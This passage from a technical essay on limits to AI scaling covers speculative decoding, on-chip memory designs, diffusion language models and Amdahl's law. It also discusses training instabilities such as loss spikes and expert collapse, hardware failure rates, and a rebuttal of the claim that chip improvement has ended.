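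The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the large model and the draft model, respectively, give to token x. When the draft model proposes x, the algorithm always accepts it if q(x) is no greater than p(x), and otherwise accepts it with probability p(x)/q(x). After a rejection, the algorithm samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so it picks only from tokens that are less probable under the draft model than under the large model.

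Suppose the large model would write "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, while the draft model writes "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20%. The large model accepts "tea" with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so "tea" appears in 60% of cases. It always accepts "coffee", which accounts for 20%. In the remaining 20% it rejects "tea" and writes "coffee" instead, which brings "coffee" up to 40%. In general, the accepted drafts and the replacements add up to the right probability for every token:

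$$\min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\max\big(0,\,p(x)-q(x)\big)=p(x)$$

If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft model writes k tokens at a time, the expected speed-up is

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{(1-a)(1+kc)}$$

where c is the time the draft model takes per token, as a fraction of one pass of the large model. With a = 0.8, k = 5 and c = 0.05, each pass produces 3.7 tokens on average and generation is about three times as fast. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model. However long the draft, an acceptance rate of 80% cannot yield more than five tokens per pass on average.

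Speculative decoding works because a processor waiting for memory has spare arithmetic capacity. In measurements on six small models, *SimpleTool* (2026) found that decoding eight sequences together took only 8.2% longer per token than decoding one. Speculative decoding uses this capacity to process one user's next few tokens together, so they share a single read of the parameters and a single set of delays between chips. It helps less when a provider already uses the spare capacity to serve other users. Still, Erdil estimates that for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, it would raise the most economical speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second while raising the cost only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

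In standard speculative decoding, the large model is idle while the draft model generates tokens. *MineDraft* (2026) describes a way to draft tokens for one batch of requests while checking another, which reduced total time by up to 39% compared with the standard method.

### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Processors can read their on-chip memory (SRAM) far faster than HBM, but SRAM holds much less. A chip from Groq has up to 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, but holds only about 230 MB. Erdil notes that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the quickest one using Nvidia chips. This agrees with the formula for the minimum time, since the cube root of 24 is about 2.9.

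Each Cerebras chip is an entire silicon wafer with 44 GB of SRAM. A model's parameters stay on the wafers, and each token passes through the layers on one wafer before moving to the next. In *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, Chieng (2026) says that the company runs models with several trillion parameters at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second. Chieng's example is Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up 1.5 TB and would fill at least 35 wafers. The speeds are the company's own figures, but they are strong evidence that large models need not be slow. Erdil's simpler formula gives GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a maximum of 148 tokens per second on H100s.

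Ma and Patterson are less optimistic about this approach because language models soon outgrew the memory on these chips, and both Groq and Cerebras had to add external memory. Davies and colleagues calculate that for small models with short prompts, designs that rely on SRAM are almost ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives when users don't need high speed.

Providers can reduce the cost by using these chips only for decoding. In November 2026, Cerebras began using ordinary AI processors to read prompts and its wafers to generate the answers. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. Nvidia announced in December that it would work with Cerebras to combine their hardware this way.

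### Memory designed for bandwidth

A fast memory of modest capacity would fill a gap between SRAM and HBM. If a model fills all the memory in a system, the time per token is at least the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth, because the processors have to read the whole model once for each token. For a 48 GB stack of HBM that delivers 1,280 GB per second, the minimum is 37.5 milliseconds. To reach 1 millisecond, a provider would have to spread the model over so many stacks that it filled only 2.7% of each, and would be paying for unused capacity to get the bandwidth.

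In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) propose removing most of the storage from an HBM stack, which makes the stack cheaper and saves energy by shortening its internal wires. One version would hold 768 MB and deliver 256 GB per second, so the processor could read all of it in 3 milliseconds. It would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary HBM but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. Their system, the Reasoning Processing Unit, would surround many small processors with this memory and devote 70% to 80% of its power to the memory connections, compared with 30% to 40% in current systems.

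In simulations with Llama 3.1 405B, the design had up to 45 times lower latency than H100s using the same power. Part of the improvement comes from better use of bandwidth. When Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four real H100s, decoding used only 32% of peak bandwidth. Manufacturers don't yet make the proposed memory, so the 45-fold figure remains a prediction.

### Diffusion language models

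Diffusion language models generate multiple tokens in each pass. A typical one starts with a block of blanks and predicts all the missing tokens at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, then predicts the rest again with the kept tokens as added context. If it fills a block of 64 tokens in 16 passes, it generates four tokens per pass on average. Each pass takes more arithmetic than a pass of ordinary decoding, but Ma and Patterson consider arithmetic easier to supply than memory bandwidth or lower latency.

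A model that guesses several tokens in one pass must decide how many of them to keep. When it chooses two tokens in the same pass, neither choice can depend on the other. If a sentence could end with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model might write "New Angeles". Keeping fewer guesses per pass avoids such errors but takes more passes. *TACG* (2026) proposes a rule for when to commit to a token, and compares a standard decoder that uses blocks of 32 tokens with its own version, which uses blocks of 64.

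Diffusion also cannot remove the need for many passes in a long calculation where each step depends on the previous result, because each pass still has a fixed number of layers.

### Parallel agents and Amdahl's law

An AI system can also finish sooner by dividing a task among several copies of a model. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, describes how much this can help. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

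$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If agents can share 90% of a task, ten of them finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. This calculation leaves out the time the agents spend dividing up the work and combining the results.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster chips can speed up a whole task. If a coding agent spends 80% of its time writing tokens and 20% waiting for tests to run, generating tokens ten times as fast makes the whole task only 3.6 times as fast. Something similar may have happened when Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable took 78 hours and 27 minutes, so Sol was 7 times as fast overall, although it wrote tokens 11 times as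 fast. If both models had written the same number of tokens, the difference would imply that Fable spent about 6% of its time on something other than writing. But they probably wrote different amounts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to Amdahl's law.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some tasks stay serial on any hardware. When a programmer is looking for a bug, each test result determines what to test next. A chemist may have to wait for one reaction before planning another, and in a negotiation each offer depends on the reply to the last. More agents can explore more possibilities at once, but they still have to wait for the results that later steps depend on.

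Generating tokens one at a time limits how quickly an AI system can react. In a tenth of a second, a model can write about 7 tokens at 68 tokens per second, or 75 at 750 tokens per second, and reading the input takes some of that time. Latency also limits how long a single line of reasoning can get before a deadline. In a day, a model can write about 6 million tokens at the lower speed and 65 million at the higher one.

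The forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that getting from any evidence to a conclusion takes a minimum number of steps, so even a superintelligence could not reason arbitrarily fast from scratch. The author, a pseudonymous computer scientist, does not prove this or estimate the number, and explicitly denies that it limits intelligence. Training lets a system store patterns and reuse them instead of working them out again for each problem. A larger model can store more of these patterns and may therefore need fewer steps. If it takes twice as long per token as a smaller model but needs only a third as many tokens, it finishes in two-thirds of the time.

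## Optimisation instability in large networks

One argument for a cap on scaling is that training failures get worse with size, until nobody can train a larger or deeper network. Early deep networks often failed to learn at all. In modern training runs, the loss can suddenly jump, and occasionally it never comes back down.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

To adjust an early layer, the training program must calculate how a change there would affect the loss. The chain rule gives this gradient as a product, with one factor for each layer between the early layer and the output. If every factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks over 100 layers to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its size, and the early layers hardly learn. If every factor is 1.1, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold, and a single update can ruin the network.

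Engineers largely solved this instability with two design changes. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). The layer then multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′(x), which stays near 1 if the layer makes only a small change. If each layer's factor is 1.01, the gradient grows only 2.7-fold over 100 layers. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size at every layer, so they can't grow or shrink steadily with depth.

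In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on its own training data. With residual connections, they trained a 152-layer network. Three years later, Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained a 10,000-layer image classifier without residual connections or normalisation, by choosing initial weights that kept the factors by which each layer scales the gradient close to 1. Depth alone therefore doesn't make training impossible.

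### Steps that are too large

Large language models brought a different problem, the loss spike. The loss spiked roughly 20 times while Google was training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team restarted each time from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Meta's team had similar trouble with its OPT model and restarted with a lower learning rate, the number that sets the size of each update.

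These methods rescued the runs but did not remove the cause. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that, in small models, skipping the data only delayed the next spike. Small models are useful for this research because they can have the same problems as large ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two known failures of large runs in models as small as a few million parameters by raising the learning rate.

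The simplest way for training to fail is to overshoot. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step with learning rate η gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ. With λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step lands on the other side of the minimum, 1.5 times as far away. After 20 steps, the distance is over 3,000 times as large as at the start.

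A real network's curvature differs by direction, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit. As Wortsman and colleagues explain, curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit. The loss then jumps, the parameters move into a flatter region, and training continues. This would explain why many spikes go away by themselves. AdamW complicates this because it divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If gradients suddenly grow, the average lags and the next few steps are too large.

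Developers have two standard protections. With warm-up, they start at a tiny learning rate and raise it over the first few thousand steps, which gives the network time to reach a flatter region. With gradient clipping, they scale down any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, usually 1, which limits the damage from one strange batch of text.

Wider networks also need their learning rates adjusted. Each unit in a wide layer adds up many inputs. AdamW changes every weight by about the same amount whatever the width, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so doubling the width doubles the effect of a step on the sum. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's method, µP, compensates by lowering the learning rate of such layers in proportion to their width. A developer can then find the best learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Wortsman and colleagues confirmed that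 with µP the best learning rate stayed the same as models grew, but they found that the method did not lower the loss or make models more tolerant of a badly chosen learning rate.

### Growing attention scores

An attention score comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, a query from one token and a key from another. Scores of 10 and 12 convert to weights of 12% and 88%. If the scores grow tenfold, to 100 and 120, the lower-scoring token's weight falls to about two billionths. The gradient through these weights almost disappears, so training can no longer easily correct them.

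Query–key normalisation prevents this by rescaling both lists to a standard size before multiplying them. Wortsman and colleagues found that without it, larger models failed at lower learning rates than smaller ones. A 1.2-billion-parameter model that used the normalisation trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3, around a thousand times what large runs use.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" (Wortsman et al., 2023) also describes a failure that was predicted from smaller models. Every run whose highest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged, and the trend in smaller models suggested that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. The model diverged when trained at that rate. A similar search found a poorly documented problem. Gradients get smaller in larger networks, and they were approaching the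 size of a constant that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ fixed the problem.

Moonshot AI could not use query–key normalisation for its trillion-parameter model because the model's compressed attention cache never stores the full keys. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes an alternative, QK-Clip, which checks the highest attention score in every head after each update. If a score exceeds 100, QK-Clip scales down the weights that produce that head's queries and keys. For a score of 400, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100. In an earlier 53-billion-parameter test without QK-Clip, scores had quickly passed 1,000. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and after about 30% of the run its scores had settled below the limit on their own.

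### Rounding errors

In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. The network's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and a difference of 1 between two scores makes one token 2.7 times as probable as the other. If the scores are around 300, rounding can erase that difference.

Chen and colleagues explain that AdamW makes all the scores drift by the same amount. In principle this leaves the probabilities unchanged, but rounding turns the drift into a problem. They trained two 404-million-parameter models at different learning rates on 240 tokens per parameter, 12 times the usual recommendation. The losses were almost identical for most of training, but then the model with the higher learning rate began to get worse and never recovered.

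In tests on a smaller model, the run with the lowest precision in the last layer failed first, a run with mixed precision failed later, and one with 32-bit arithmetic in that layer stayed stable. So a developer can prevent this failure by raising the precision of only the last layer. Another remedy, which Google introduced with PaLM, adds a small penalty to the loss when the scores drift too far from zero.

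The experiments used deliberately high learning rates and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, but a large run provides similar evidence. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of the loss spikes in a mixture-of-experts model's training to low precision and to a few extremely large values inside the network. When the team began clipping these values partway through training, the loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without clipping.

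### Imbalance among experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that gets more tokens learns more, which can lead the router to choose it even more often. Eventually a few experts process most of the tokens, and the rest learn too little to be useful.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Arcee, is a rare published account of failed training runs. At first the loss fell normally and the load looked balanced across experts. Then the load became increasingly uneven, some experts collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and adjusting the normalisation didn't help. The team also added a penalty on large scores, but a bug set its weight to zero. Arcee did eventually train the model.

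Many developers add a balancing term to the loss to spread the load across experts, but this term can fall even as the load becomes less even. In one run in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which weighted the term heavily, the busiest expert's load rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average while the balancing term fell throughout.

DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes while training its 1.6-trillion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Two remedies worked. One limits the extreme values directly, and the other lets the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the network, which breaks the feedback between the two. The second remedy slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the training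 program switches it on only after a spike. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

### Several residual streams

DeepSeek-V4 also replaces the single residual connection with four parallel streams, which a small matrix mixes at every layer. This adds capacity with little overhead, but *mHC* (2025) found that unrestricted mixing made the signal diverge. As in the original problem, the effects of the matrices multiply from layer to layer.

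The solution is to require every matrix to have no negative entries, with each row and column adding up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the signal. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so this holds at any depth.

The guarantee covers only the mixing. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that extreme values still built up in a deep model because the design could multiply each layer's output by up to two before adding it to the streams. The team gradually lowered that limit to one during training. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that restricting the matrices also limits what the network can express.

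### Whether larger models are less stable

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, provides the best public comparison. It reports every spike and rollback in six pretraining runs. A spike is when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

| Parameters | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
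|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1.1 million | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 450,000 | 154 | 40 | 8.9 |

The largest model was the least stable, but instability did not increase steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model needed more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion one, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. The smaller model had twice the learning rate, which may partly explain the difference.

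Some of the largest model's loss spikes recurred after restarts. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The program restarted from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place until the engineers went back 3,500 steps. About a thousand steps later, the run got stuck again, and the program restarted from one checkpoint more than 40 times before restarting from a slightly earlier one got past the problem. The run still finished, and its longest rollback lost less than 1% of the total steps.

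Other large runs went more smoothly. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without any rollbacks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike during pretraining. Spikes also don't always cause lasting damage. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a biology model recovered from every spike without intervention, and checkpoints from before and after the spikes performed about equally well on new data.

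### Instability in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a source of instability because developers usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another. Both programs use the same parameters, but they do arithmetic in a different order and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. If the probabilities differed by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 22,000. Real differences partly cancel out, but the model is still trained on answers generated by a slightly different model, and *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) notes that this can make training collapse.

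One correction weights each update by the ratio of the two probabilities. Another reduces the rounding error. In 2025 Penghui Qi and colleagues proposed doing this by switching from bfloat16 back to an older 16-bit format whose steps are eight times finer.

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable, because a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, which changes the output far more than the rounding itself. The paper on aligning routers describes a method that records which experts the model used when it generated an answer and makes the training program use the same ones. This prevented the collapse in the paper's tests.

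Training can also fail because the model assigns too much probability to one way of answering. It then stops producing alternatives and has nothing new to learn from. This happened to the *smallest* K2-Horizon model during training on mathematics, and the team avoided it by alternating mathematics with coding.

There is much less evidence about how reinforcement learning scales than about how pretraining does. In the largest public study, from 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training methods. With a stable method, they could predict the later results of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its earlier part. Scores followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling specific to the method and the set of problems. Changing the method moved the ceiling. For example, using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

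Recent open models don't show how long a single reinforcement learning run can last. The reinforcement learning for the largest K2-Horizon model took only 4.7 days, because the team trained five specialists in parallel and merged them. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4, then taught a single model to imitate them.

### Hardware failures

Training can also stop because a chip or cable breaks, which has nothing to do with the mathematics of learning. If each chip causes an interruption once every m hours on average, and failures are independent, n chips together cause n/m interruptions per hour. The average time between interruptions is therefore

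$$T = \frac{m}{n}$$

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. That implies about 5.8 years of chip-time per interruption. The table compares this run with two newer ones, assuming eight chips per server for the second.

| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-time per interruption |
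|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 78 hours | 4.5 years |

The last row is based on only 17 failures. The second row, from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), suggests that reliability per chip has improved since Llama 3. Even so, at these two rates a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 30 to 50 minutes, and a run on a million chips every 3 to 5 minutes. Cables alone could cause stops this often, since *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour.

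The time lost to interruptions depends on how long recovery takes. If every interruption stops the whole run for 10 minutes, the run loses about 5% of its time with 3.1 hours of work between interruptions, 25% with 30 minutes, and 77% with 3 minutes. A design that stops every chip whenever one fails therefore has a practical size limit, but that limit is an engineering bottleneck. Developers can raise it by recovering faster, or by letting the other copies of the model continue while the one with the failed chip restarts.

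Recovery from failures has improved a great deal. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that Meta spent 56% of OPT's training time dealing with failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that over 90% of the time for Llama 3 went on useful training, and the run on 32,000 chips achieved 95% to 97%. Many faults don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites one study of 256 chips in which restarting the program fixed 73% of failures, though the figure was only 23% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. However, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100 as on the older A100, perhaps because the H100 has more memory.

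The most troublesome faults produce wrong numbers without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that this silent corruption caused six of Llama 3's interruptions, and that Google estimated it happened every week or two while training Gemini. The corruption can look like instability in the model. In the 32,000-chip run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

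### No theorem, and few published failures

No known theorem implies that instability must grow without limit as networks get larger. The NP-hardness results concern finding weights that fit arbitrary data, not whether gradient descent diverges. As in the bowl example, if the curvature never exceeds λ, a step along the exact gradient with a learning rate below 2/λ lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. Real training uses noisy gradients and rounded numbers, so this is not a complete guarantee, but a low enough learning rate prevents simple overshooting in a network of any size.

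Instability could still limit scaling if the safe learning rate fell so quickly that large models needed far too many steps. The K2-Horizon models show no sign of this. The 375-billion-parameter model was about 100 times the size of the 3.7-billion one, but its peak learning rate was about a third as high. However, Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate, even with query–key normalisation, and that adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than adding width. Developers of larger models may therefore have less room for error and need more small test runs.

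Most of this evidence comes from models that companies finished and released. A company that abandons a run has little reason to publish the details, so the public record probably makes large-scale training look more reliable than it is. Developers also define spikes differently, so a run that shows no spikes on a graph might have dozens under K2-Horizon's definition. The strongest evidence for a cap would be a well-documented run that kept failing after its developers had tried the known remedies. The failures at Arcee and DeepSeek came closest, but both companies went on to train their models.

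## The argument that hardware improvement is ending

Even if developers can keep very large runs stable, they still need computation they can afford, and for decades better chips have supplied part of it. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that chips have now almost stopped improving. Dettmers is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on quantisation. His argument about hardware and scaling has five steps:

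1. As transistors shrink, moving data becomes more expensive relative to arithmetic.
2. Performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features, and engineers have now used these up.
3. Linear progress needs exponential resources.
4. The transformer is already close to the physical optimum, so a better network design cannot make up for stagnant chips.
5. Scaling therefore has one or two years left.

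### Distance on a chip

A processor has a small cache beside its arithmetic units and larger caches further away. Dettmers points out that they all use the same kind of memory, yet the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less to improve the movement of data.

He adds that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. But chip designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to the length.

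Dettmers also says that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but could not supply it with data. The Hong–Kung bound supports him. With the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin, such a chip would have to do about 520,000 operations per byte fetched, so it would need to hold a tile of 520,000 × 520,000 numbers in fast memory. At one byte each, that is 270 GB, almost as much as the HBM attached to a Rubin chip.

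However, that chip would be 570 times as fast as Rubin, and for now data movement is keeping up with arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

Dettmers's list of one-off features includes 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation), HBM, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Testing whether anything else has improved requires removing the effect of lower precision. Epoch AI does this by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Doubling the operations per second by halving the precision therefore leaves the score unchanged.

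By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The table shows individual Nvidia chips. The P100's score is calculated from Epoch AI's statement that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective.

| Chip | Year | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.63 |
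| H100, at its 2023 price | 2022 | 0.80 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.72 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.30 |

Performance per dollar rose tenfold in the four years to 2020, a period in which Tensor Cores arrived, and 3.7-fold in the next five years. Annual growth slowed from about 78% to 30%, so Dettmers is right that the fastest gains are in the past, but performance per dollar did not peak in 2018.

The adjustment for precision is imperfect because it uses whichever number format gives each chip its best score. The GB300 scores higher than the GB200 because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. Without the GB300, the improvement since the A100 is between 25% and 30% a year.

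Hardware progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the GB200 and GB300. Anyone who looked at the data in mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped.

The price of computation depends on more than chip technology. Nvidia charges a high margin, so competition could make computation cheaper even if chips didn't improve. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis rated Amazon's Trainium3 above Nvidia's GB300 for inference performance per dollar of total cost. The memory shortage, however, raises prices. Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices, so it doesn't show whether performance per dollar kept improving in 2026.

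### How much came from lower precision

The speed of a single chip is a measure that doesn't depend on prices. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for peak arithmetic speed, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 4 | 4-fold | 41% |
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 17.5 | 9-fold | 72% |
| Fastest available | 1.98 (8-bit) | 35 (4-bit) | 18-fold | 105% |

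At a fixed precision of 16 bits, speed grew 41% a year, no worse than the long-run average of 36% in Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. But a factor of two in the fourfold gain came from putting two large pieces of silicon in each package instead of one. Always using the fastest format gave an 18-fold gain, and lower precision and the circuits built for it account for about half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

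Earlier progress also came partly from special features. According to a 2019 estimate quoted in Epoch AI's work on price-performance, GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years with circuits that multiply and add 16-bit numbers in one operation. Dettmers's claim therefore depends on whether anything will follow 4-bit arithmetic.

Dettmers is probably right about precision. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also concludes that developers have captured most of the easy gains, since common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can hardly shrink further. Dettmers's own research on the best number of bits led him to expect only trade-offs from now on, such as saving memory by computing less efficiently. He still expects some improvement from faster HBM and better ways to package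 several pieces of silicon together. If precision stops falling but other improvements continue, growth in a chip's top speed would drop from about 105% a year to about 40%.

Energy efficiency has also kept improving. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years, and the H100 does up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an improvement of roughly 32% a year, which is a little below the long-run trend of 40%.

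### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who also leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but argues that developers are far from reaching them. Training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%.

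The 20% figure depends partly on which peak one uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, so the run, which used both 8-bit and 16-bit formats, averaged 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak or 35% of their 16-bit peak.

Better software can still make existing hardware faster. Nvidia reports that updates to its inference library made the GB200 up to five times as fast within four months on tasks that need quick responses, though this is a vendor's best case. Low utilisation during inference is harder to fix, because much of it comes from waiting for memory.

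But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run at 20% has at most a fivefold gain left. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Perfect software would therefore provide one more year of growth at that rate. The room for better utilisation is a good answer to the claim that progress has already stopped, but it doesn't remove an eventual limit.

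Fu also argues that today's models reflect what older chips could do. Epoch AI's sales data support this. Blackwell chips first appear in the data in late 2024, and a year later they made up 79% of spending on AI chips. The Next Web (2026) did not link them to a frontier model until September 2026, when it discussed OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put that run's scale at "100K+", presumably meaning chips. When Dettmers suggested in 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, he was judging models that mostly predated Blackwell.

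### What equal steps of progress cost

The claim that "linear progress needs exponential resources" is true of a scaling law, and for loss it even understates the resources needed. In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.157 above the floor. If a developer lowers it in steps of 0.04, the first step multiplies the required computation by about 5, the second by another 10 and the third by another 60. A fourth step is impossible because it would take the loss below the floor.

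However, users care about whether a model can finish a task, and Sinha and colleagues' formula shows how much small gains in accuracy per step matter in long tasks. The table applies the formula to a 1,000-step task, on the assumption that the model starts with an error rate of 0.5% per step and that each tenfold increase in computation cuts that rate by a third, as it does the reducible loss. Nobody has shown that error rates on real tasks follow loss this closely.

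| Computation | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 37% |

A model that almost never finished the task now finishes it more than a third of the time. But the last two increases in computation, each ten times as large as the one before, added only 12 and 15 percentage points. Computation still has to grow exponentially to produce roughly steady gains.

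Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities shows the same pattern. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, while training computation has grown exponentially. Yet models without reasoning had gained only 6 points a year. A better method can therefore greatly change how much progress a given increase in resources produces.

### Who was paying for the exponential

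Dettmers's prediction of an imminent limit depends on his claim that improving GPUs used to offset the exponentially growing need for resources, so companies paid roughly linear costs for linear progress. He argues that GPUs have stopped improving, so costs now grow exponentially.

Epoch AI's figures contradict this account. The growth in training computation is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar:

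$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2 \text{ per year}$$

The cost of training frontier models was therefore already growing 3.5-fold a year. Better chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in training computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. If performance per dollar stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, a tenfold increase in training computation would take about 22 months instead of 17.

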